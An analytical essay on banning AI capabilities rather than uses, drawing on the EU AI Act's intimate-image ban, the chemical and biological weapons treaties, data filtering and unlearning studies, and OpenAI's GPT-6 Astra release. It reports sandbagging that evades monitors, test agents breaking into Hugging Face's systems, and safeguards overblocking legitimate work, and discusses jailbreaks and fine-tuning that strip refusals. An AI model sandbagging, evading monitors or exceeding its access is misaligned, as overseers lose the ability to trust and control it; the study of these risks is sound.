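The second test mentions capabilities but does not forbid them. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. However, they may not release that capability without adequate protection. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so an occasional failure does not by itself put the provider in breach. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

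Because the tests are separate, a system can be illegal to sell but legal to use. An architect who draws houses with a poorly protected image generator does not break the law, though the generator's provider may. Someone who gets around a well-protected generator's safeguards to make a nude image of a classmate breaks the rule, even if the provider has complied. A deployer who produces such an image by accident is not covered.

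An authority can also act on the second test before there is a victim. The word "reproducible" suggests that testers would ask the system for the material several times to see whether it supplies it. Testing for child abuse material raises a legal problem, since making the material is normally a crime. The preamble therefore leaves room for legitimate testing where national law provides a defense.

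The ban on intimate images is narrow. It excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions, and editing that does not expose more of the body, such as changing the background. This precision makes the ban easier to apply than many of the proposed red lines. But legislators could be this precise only because they knew what the forbidden result looks like, which is much less clear for power-seeking.

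Enforcement has been slower than legislation. The EU AI Act's original prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement and that responsibility was spread across many national bodies. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's telecommunications and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding.

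Fines for breaking the new bans can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. On the bans' first day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs.

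On the same day, nine of the ten most popular websites of this kind in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites via Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the ban. But these websites exist to do what the law forbids, so nobody needed to test a capability or prove a hidden purpose to identify them. The remaining obstacle was finding an authority ready to act.

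## What do the chemical and biological weapons treaties show about banning use and banning possession?

Governments have mostly forbidden uses of AI rather than capabilities, and they began the same way with chemical and biological weapons. They banned the use of both in 1925, but did not agree to ban possession of biological weapons until 1972 or of chemical weapons until 1993. A possession ban is arms control's closest equivalent to a capability prohibition, because a state can break it without attacking anyone.

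| | Geneva Protocol (1925) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main acts it forbids | Use in war | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and use |
| If an enemy breaks it | The duty toward that enemy lapses | The duty continues | The duty continues |
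| Verification | None | No inspectorate | Declarations and inspections |

### How a use ban became a promise not to strike first

The Geneva Protocol bans only the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods. It does not mention making or storing them, and the parties agree to be bound only "as between themselves" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other*, 1925).

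Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that these words make the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war breaks it, the other side may answer with the same kind of weapon. It also does not protect an enemy that has not joined, such as a colony or an insurgent group.

Many governments stated this explicitly when they joined. A list from about 1991 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1925) includes 37 parties whose reservations end their obligation toward an enemy that breaks the Protocol. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China were among them. The American reservation covers only chemical weapons, so the United States kept the right to answer a chemical attack in kind but not a biological one. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, according to Zanders.

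The reservations and the contractual form turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Such an agreement gives states a reason to keep weapons, because a state without any cannot retaliate in kind. The United States eventually declared nearly 30,000 metric tons of chemical weapons and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The Soviet Union had joined the Protocol in 1928 and the United States in 1975, but the Protocol did not prohibit either from holding these stocks.

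The Protocol nevertheless had legal effects decades later. Zanders credits it with giving the UN Secretary-General a legal basis to investigate alleged chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Its wording also helped define the use of chemical weapons as a war crime in the statute of the International Criminal Court.

### Why the negotiators stopped at use

Diplomats had discussed limits on production before 1925. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, argued that peacetime limits on production would not restrict use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought it would be impossible to prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. But he expected stopping gas manufacture to be even harder than stopping gun manufacture, because many of the ingredients also had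 commercial uses.

At the 1925 conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Nearly all the delegates on the conference's military committee thought this would achieve little without a general ban on chemical warfare. Countries with a large chemical industry could have kept making gas, while countries without one could no longer have bought it. A country that obeyed might also face one that had not joined. Russia, for example, was not at the conference.

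According to Zanders, the delegates realized that only a worldwide ban on developing and producing the weapons could remove the threat for everyone. Their conference had no mandate to negotiate such a ban, so they agreed on a separate ban on use that any state could sign.

The objection to the export ban also applies to an AI agreement that restricts only the spread of dangerous models. If a few countries kept advanced cyberattack systems and promised not to export them, other countries would have good reason to build their own.

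The Protocol covers biological weapons because Poland insisted. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski argued that germs were cheaper and easier to produce than gas, and that a state could make them in complete secrecy. Once released, they would spread beyond the attacker's control and harm soldiers and civilians alike. The American delegate accepted Poland's amendment immediately, although his instructions did not mention biological weapons.

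The United States still treated the two weapons differently around 1970, when it renounced biological weapons altogether but only the first use of chemical ones, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One plausible reason is that biological weapons can't be aimed, which makes them of little use to the state that owns them.

AI that copies itself from machine to machine would resemble germs in this respect, so states might find it easier to give up than an obedient tool for cyberattacks. But, as Sosnkowski's point about secrecy implies, it is hard to be sure that others have renounced a weapon that is cheap to make in secret, even if the weapon is easy to give up.

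### A possession ban without inspectors

On paper, the 1972 convention corrected the Protocol's main weakness. Its parties commit never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The commitment applies "under any circumstances". Zanders emphasizes this phrase because it means each state commits itself separately, and a breach by one party does not release the others.

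The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly continued its biological weapons program. Talks on a protocol to add verification failed in 2001.

The Soviet program shows that a possession ban does not remove the fear of a rival's stock unless states can check that the stock is gone. The ban may even leave a state that obeys it worse off, because that state gives up its weapons while its rival secretly keeps some. A possession ban also needs more active checking than a use ban, because a hidden laboratory, like an unreleased AI model, has no victims to report it.

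### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. Every state except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan has joined.

In July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last chemical munition that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. OPCW (2023) reported that its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tons since 1997. American and Russian weapons made up nearly all of that total.

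The convention had to ban chemical weapons without shutting down the chemical industry, since many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses. It does so with the general purpose criterion, which League committees developed after 1925 and which is also at the heart of the biological convention. Under Article II, which OPCW reproduces on its website, a toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Its type and quantity must also fit the purpose. There are four kinds of permitted purpose:

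- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Chlorine is the standard example. The world produces and uses more than 55 million metric tons of it a year, according to The Trench's blog article *What is a chemical weapon?*. Chlorine is a weapon when an army puts it into bombs, but not when a waterworks holds it for disinfection. An inspector could reasonably doubt the waterworks' stated purpose if it bought a hundred times as much chlorine as it needed, or containers suited only to an attack.

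The type and quantity of a chemical are evidence of its purpose, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on what the owner says. This makes a possession ban that depends on purpose easier to enforce than it sounds.

The criterion also covers weapons that don't exist yet. Article II defines a toxic chemical by its effects on living things, regardless of its origin or how it is made. If a state used AI to design a new nerve agent as a weapon, it would break the convention even though the chemical wasn't on any list. A new rule might still be necessary to stop the AI system from helping.

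### Lists for the inspectors

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what inspectors monitor. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, only in small amounts under strict supervision. Schedule 2 contains key weapons ingredients that have more commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals of far greater commercial importance.

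Numerical limits exempt small or accidental producers. For example, a plant that can make less than one metric ton a year of the chemicals concerned does not count as a weapons production facility.

Chlorine is not in any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The Trench explains that the volumes of chlorine would make inspection impossible, and that no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed anyone would choose it as a weapon again. But in 2017, jets dropped chlorine and sarin, a nerve agent, on the Syrian town of Ltamenah, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

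The chlorine attack was illegal anyway, because the convention states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Russia still tends to emphasize the schedules over the general criterion, and according to The Trench this influences its position on chlorine. A list makes inspection easier, but if the treaty relied only on a list, a government could claim that anything missing from it was allowed.

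National governments are responsible for much of the control of unlisted chemicals. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls to stop people from diverting these chemicals into weapons.

People writing AI rules face a similar choice. A fixed set of tests for dangerous knowledge would be easy to apply but would miss abilities nobody had thought of. A broad clause about purpose would cover them, but the parties would argue more often about whether someone had broken it.

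### Tear gas

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the convention lets states possess tear gas and other riot-control agents and use them for domestic law enforcement, provided that they declare which types they hold. States may not use them as a method of warfare. This is a use prohibition in a treaty that otherwise bans possession.

The rule lets a state hold large amounts of tear gas, and its neighbors have to trust it not to use the gas in battle. This is tolerable because the effects wear off soon after exposure, so a stock of tear gas threatens a neighbor far less than a stock of nerve agent would.

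A similar distinction could help with AI. A use ban may be enough for software that infers employees' emotions, because regulators can stop the practice before it does irreversible damage, and no country has to fear a surprise attack with it. The case for banning possession is stronger where a single use could kill thousands of people or disable a country's defenses.

### What inspectors missed in Syria

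Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, according to AP (2026). It declared 26 sites. The OPCW later found evidence that Bashar al-Assad's government had repeatedly used chemical weapons, but the government denied it.

Inspectors could not reach many of the suspected sites until after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW now believes more than 100 further sites may be connected to the program. In May 2026 it reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They included the type of rocket used in the 2013 attack and the type of bomb used in two 2017 attacks, according to Military Times.

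Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discoveries confirmed its earlier assessment that Assad's government had withheld information about the extent of its program (AWP, *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*). By September 2026 the new government had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency reported in November that the OPCW's new head had praised the country's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

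The total of 72,304 metric tons therefore includes only what states declared. While the government that ran the Syrian program was in power, inspections gave the OPCW grounds for suspicion but did not reveal the full program. The 2013 declaration was a written record that investigators could later compare with the weapons they found. Under the Geneva Protocol, Syria could legally have kept all of its bombs, and investigators would have had only the attacks as evidence.

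### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that banning use alone leaves each side afraid of what its rival still holds. Suppose two hostile states promised not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids, but both kept agents that could do it. Neither could be sure that the other would keep its promise in a crisis, so each would want its own agents ready, and the agreement would amount to a promise not to strike first.

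A promise not to use AI for cyberattacks might be less stable than the promise not to use gas. An army that suffers a gas attack usually knows who its enemy is, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to retaliate against. Fear of retaliation would then restrain the attacker less.

Supporters of use bans can reply that the Geneva Protocol prepared the way for the two later treaties that banned possession, and Zanders's history supports this. But those treaties came 47 and 68 years after the Protocol. That would be a very long time to wait for a possession ban on AI, and a use ban might not lead to one.

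The purpose clause is also worth copying. An AI version might forbid anyone to hold a model that would substantially help someone make biological weapons, except for vaccine research, protection or other peaceful purposes. The type of model and the number of people with access would have to fit the purpose. A laboratory could then let a small, vetted staff use a powerful biological model, but offering it to the public would be hard to justify. This wording would also require the developer to show that its purpose was permitted.

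People draw different lessons for AI from the weapons treaties. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites them for the principle that some risks call for a ban rather than mitigation. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes an international body to check compliance, which is closer to what the OPCW does for chemical weapons. Unlike the principle, the inspection system is a useful precedent only if AI models are similar to chemicals in some way.

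The OPCW has discussed AI mainly as a problem for its treaty. When the last declared chemical weapons had been destroyed, its director-general, Fernando Arias, warned that the interaction of chemistry, biology and AI was one of several developments that would test the treaty's relevance.

### Where the parallel fails

The most serious difference between chemical weapons and AI models is that models can be copied. After a state destroys a ton of mustard gas in front of inspectors, it needs ingredients, equipment and a plant to replace it. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a developer can copy it quickly and at almost no cost. If a state deleted a model in front of inspectors, they could not tell whether it had kept another copy. Syria's hidden bombs were still there for inspectors to find more than a decade later, but a hidden copy of a model could fit on a few storage drives.

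Training an advanced model from scratch is more like building a chemical plant, because it takes large amounts of specialized computing power. A possession ban would therefore be easier to enforce before a model exists than afterward.

Quantity also has no obvious meaning for a model. A few grams of nerve agent could plausibly be for testing gas masks, but several tons could not. One copy of a model can help any number of people, given enough computers to run it. Regulators could count the people who have access, or measure the computing power used to run the model. Either figure might be some evidence of purpose, but the owner can change both within hours, which isn't possible with a chemical stockpile.

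The third difference is that one model can serve many purposes at once. The owner of a cylinder of chlorine has to choose between disinfecting water and poisoning people, and the gas is used up either way. A general-purpose model can help a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner at the same time. The purpose therefore depends on the request, so a clause about the purpose of holding a model would in practice become a rule about how people may use it or which requests it may answer.

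The parallel works better for specialized systems. A model trained only to design more lethal toxins would resemble a Schedule 1 chemical, since it would have few peaceful uses, and governments could confine it to one supervised facility. A general model's dangerous abilities are much harder to separate from its useful ones.

The three weapons treaties also contain no real precedent for a rule against AI systems doing things that nobody asked for, such as breaking into computers or resisting shutdown. They were written on the assumption that a state or a person decides to make or use the weapon. Germs that spread beyond an attacker's control come closest to an exception, but they do not behave in these ways.

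## Does a model that refuses comply with a ban on the capability?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that keeps nerve agent in a locked and guarded bunker still holds a forbidden stockpile. Similarly, AI developers usually leave a dangerous ability in the model and restrict access to it, by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that block forbidden answers. Whether such a model breaks a rule that "no system may be able to" do something depends on which of three possible meanings of "able" the rule's writers intended.

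| Reading | The developer complies if | What this permits | What ends compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the knowledge or skill, even after testers remove its refusals | Releasing the model to anyone | Someone teaches the model what it lacks |
| Refusal | The model has the ability but declines to use it | Building and selling a model that knows how to do the forbidden thing | A user words a request so that the model answers, or someone trains the refusals away |
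| Service | The model, its filters and the checks on its users together stop the forbidden help from reaching anyone | Building a model that would help if asked directly, and running it behind filters | The filters fail, or the model leaves the service |

Strictly, a capability ban requires that a model be unable to do the prohibited thing, so a model can violate it while refusing every request. If refusing were enough to comply, a capability ban would add almost nothing to a behavior ban, since a model that always refused would satisfy both.

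The usual wording of capability bans supports the service reading. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that no AI "system" should be able to cross their red lines, and a system includes its filters. But under this reading, a company could train a model to design weapons and comply by putting a filter in front of it.

### How testers look for an ability

Testing a model that refuses mostly measures its refusals, so developers find out what it can do by testing a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities, also calls for the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and guides it through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers should also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), as an attacker could.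 Automated tests come first, and experts may follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies.

The most direct test is a human uplift trial. Researchers divide people without expert training into two groups, let only one use the model, and compare how far each gets with a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, so a model could cross it without being better than a rival's chatbot.

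When a model fails a capability test, the result shows less than a pass would, partly because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after testing ends. Someone may build better scaffolding a month after release that lets the same model do things it could not do in the test. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

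A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when the company told the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being caught. This weakens the assurance that testers get from reading a model's written reasoning, though it is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

Passing a test proves an ability only if the test resembles the forbidden task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use proxies such as multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on one widely used set of four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options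 alone. Answers can also leak into a model's training data. After Astra scored 100% on a public test of cyberattack skills, OpenAI built a new one from 20 software flaws disclosed more recently.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer who wants a model to be unable to help with a weapon can try to keep the relevant knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). For some models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological vocabulary, which was about 8% of the documents. For others, they used a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, to keep harmless documents in part of the data that would otherwise have been removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power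 used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the proxy questions, but no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier post-training protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

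The study by O'Brien and colleagues is the best evidence that a developer can build inability into a model, but the attack it tested took only about 17 hours on two chips. They concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless proxy dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would need rarer expertise. They did not test how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

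The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was supplied to them, as a search tool might do. Filtering therefore does not reliably remove the capability from a model that has such a tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the material without the model, so its help would be limited. That is reasonable for facts anyone can look up, but less so where the hard part is understanding them. A further technique, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using such text. No protection the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

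Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied whether filtering training data works better or worse as models grow. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. These models were small, and weak even for their size. The filtering removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a history article that mentions a disease would lose only the medical words.

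The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered model scored close to chance. It also lost a little ability in biology, the nearest subject the filtering was meant to preserve. The effect grew with model size throughout the range tested. That is encouraging for larger models, but today's leading models are far bigger than any in the experiment, and medicine may be easier to separate from other subjects than weapons knowledge is.

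Filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens filtered out of its training data declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not decline noticeably more questions on other topics. So a developer can limit a model's capability and also train it to refuse.

Filtering worked less well on a model of DNA. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines Evo 2, whose developers left a large class of viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning on some of the missing viruses took little compute and restored the model's performance on close relatives it had never seen. Transfer to more distant groups was much harder, and one of two experiments showed no significant gain. Even before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations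 contained some relevant information. The recovered predictions matched laboratory measurements only weakly, though they came close to those of an unfiltered model.

The two results are compatible. Close relatives resemble each other, so a model can infer one from another, but general reading doesn't reveal the result of an experiment nobody described. Filtering probably works best where the missing knowledge is precise and appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has not reliably stopped models from producing it, and they suspect that filtering suits knowledge better than tendencies. If so, filtering could help a developer comply with a ban on weapons knowledge, but not with a rule against deception or seeking power.

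### Taking the knowledge out afterwards

Filtering training data doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from such a model by training it further. If it worked, a developer could use it to bring a banned model back into compliance.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asked about other supposedly lost facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which implies that unlearning had left most of the information in place. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, likewise concludes that current methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

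Rathi and Radford compared a leading unlearning method with filtering the training data. Before any fine-tuning, the unlearned model seemed to know less about medicine than the filtered models. But the filtered models needed up to 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary model. An inspector who only asked questions would have rated the unlearned model safer. If a ban requires that a model be unable to do something, a compliance test therefore has to include an attempt to retrain it. On present evidence, a model that has undergone unlearning complies only if the ban is read as allowing models that merely refuse.

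### Refusals and filters

Developers measure refusals by trying to get past them with specially worded requests, called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters in the finished product. The requests come from other AI models that OpenAI instructed to get past its models' refusals, so they are much harder than ordinary ones.

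A refusal rate of 91.5% would be a large improvement for a consumer product but a poor result under a ban, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, since real attempts aren't independent and the tested ones were chosen to be hard. OpenAI also runs a stricter test of persistence, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

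The finished product adds classifiers that scan requests, answers and the model's internal activity, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues expect the classifiers to greatly reduce successful attacks but not stop them all, and Rathi and Radford point out that people have also found ways around this defense that require few resources.

If a capability ban applies to the service, a regulator would have to decide how often the service's safeguards can fail before it no longer counts as "unable". The EU's ban on systems that make fake intimate images avoids this problem because it does not prohibit the ability itself. It allows occasional failures if the safeguards are adequate.

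### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies' own policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a model that crosses one does not breach the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it would soon have to rely on safeguards. It also noted that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

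OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development too. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites OpenAI's promise to halt development at this level as an example of a red line.

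The halt differs from a ban because OpenAI can end it by writing and meeting its own standard. A group of OpenAI staff recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Unlike a red line in the strict sense, the policy also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

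AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" could mean stopping nine attacks in ten or all but one in a million.

A trigger works better than a ban when a model's capabilities are uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues mention that in 2025 Anthropic, another leading developer, activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. A company can fairly easily act on such a suspicion if it only has to add safeguards. If it had to delete the model, it would have a strong incentive to keep testing until the suspicion went away.

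### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent.

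OpenAI's second reason for caution was that agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its defenses. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the two developments had made work on safeguards at every stage of training more urgent. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

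On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. A model qualifies if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

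OpenAI judged in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and released the model two days later. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a program for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, for everyone else, the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for an attack and block it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity.

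Under the inability reading, OpenAI would have broken a ban on these capabilities during development, whatever it did afterwards. Under the refusal reading, the 8.5% of jailbreak tests that Astra did not refuse would be evidence of a breach. Only the service reading could have allowed the release, and it would need to exempt the testers, because the system is designed to have these capabilities when they use it.

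OpenAI followed the main steps of its own policy, which caused some delay. But it announced the Critical designation together with its judgment that the safeguards were ready. It never publicly held a model that it rated Critical and could not yet protect, so nobody outside the company has seen how the rule on halting development works when following it is most inconvenient.

### Should only inability count?

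A strong argument for requiring inability is that safeguards can be lost when a model leaves its developer's control. Filters run on the company's computers, so anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, gets a model without filters. Refusals are part of the model's trained behavior and are copied with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, which helps only as long as the encryption and the people with access to it are reliable.

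The argument also applies to developers who never lose control of a model. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that promises are weak because the gains from breaking one may be enormous and the people in charge may change. They contrast promises with "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make the threatened act very difficult or impossible. A company's promise to keep its model's refusals switched on is weak for similar reasons, since its managers can change their minds or a government can order the company to switch them off. A model that never learned the skill comes closer to a foreclosure guarantee.

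The main objection is that nobody can prove a model lacks a capability, but it is no easier to prove that safeguards work. Both claims rest on attacks that have failed so far. Every capability test gives only a lower bound, the experiments on filtering used small models and harmless proxies, and a model can look up information it lacks. As for safeguards, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, does not establish reliability across settings.

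A better objection is that banning a capability also removes its benefits. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. During one test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the software it was attacking, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. A model without those skills would have left both for someone else to find. This argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for nerve agents, because defenders gain less from knowing what an attacker would need to know about nerve agents.

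Part of this disagreement comes from treating inability as all or nothing, when the experiments measure how much data and computing power it takes to restore a missing ability. A ban could require that restoring the ability take at least as many resources as acquiring it without the model. Under a minimum of, say, 300 million tokens of retraining, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues would probably have passed, and models with ordinary unlearning would have failed. Regulators would have to raise the minimum as computing became cheaper, and testers could report only the least demanding method they had found.

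## Can a dangerous capability be banned without banning the useful one?

A rule that requires a model to lack a dangerous ability also removes any useful skill that depends on the same knowledge. People in AI governance call an ability dual-use if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Dangerous and useful skills overlap especially closely in cybersecurity and biology.

Someone who repairs software and someone who attacks it both start by looking for mistakes in the code. Both then need to know whether a mistake matters, and the surest way to find out is to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Their work differs only in the last step, which is either to fix the mistake or to use the exploit.

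OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model the company trained for security work, to find a mistake in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. An inner barrier would normally have contained the damage, but the model also found a second flaw that led through it. An attacker would have had to do much the same work, but OpenAI reported the findings to Google, which fixed the mistake.

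In biology, useful and dangerous work often involve the same material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. Anthropic also tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapies, which use such viruses to deliver treatment, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic reports that its strongest models beat specialized protein models at this task, although it had not trained them for it.

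Leaving out special training may not keep a model from gaining dangerous skills, because those skills also seem to come with general ability. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic avoided training its model Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks and attributes the model's gains in that area to broader improvements.

Data-filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford suggest that removing dangerous knowledge from a model damages its knowledge of closely related subjects but not of distant ones. For a ban on weapons knowledge, the related subjects probably include infectious disease research. Neither team tested cybersecurity.

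### Blocking too much and blocking too little

A rule can be too broad and cover harmless systems or requests, or too narrow and miss harmful ones. Reducing one error often increases the other. A rule against something rare will also tend to catch mostly innocent people.

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is malicious and that a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks about a thousand harmless ones and, at best, the single malicious one. Almost everything it blocks is therefore harmless, even though it correctly allows 99.9% of harmless requests.

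| Share of requests that are malicious | Share of harmless requests wrongly blocked | Harmless requests blocked per malicious request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 |

The last row shows the advantage of applying a filter only to subjects where malicious requests are relatively common.

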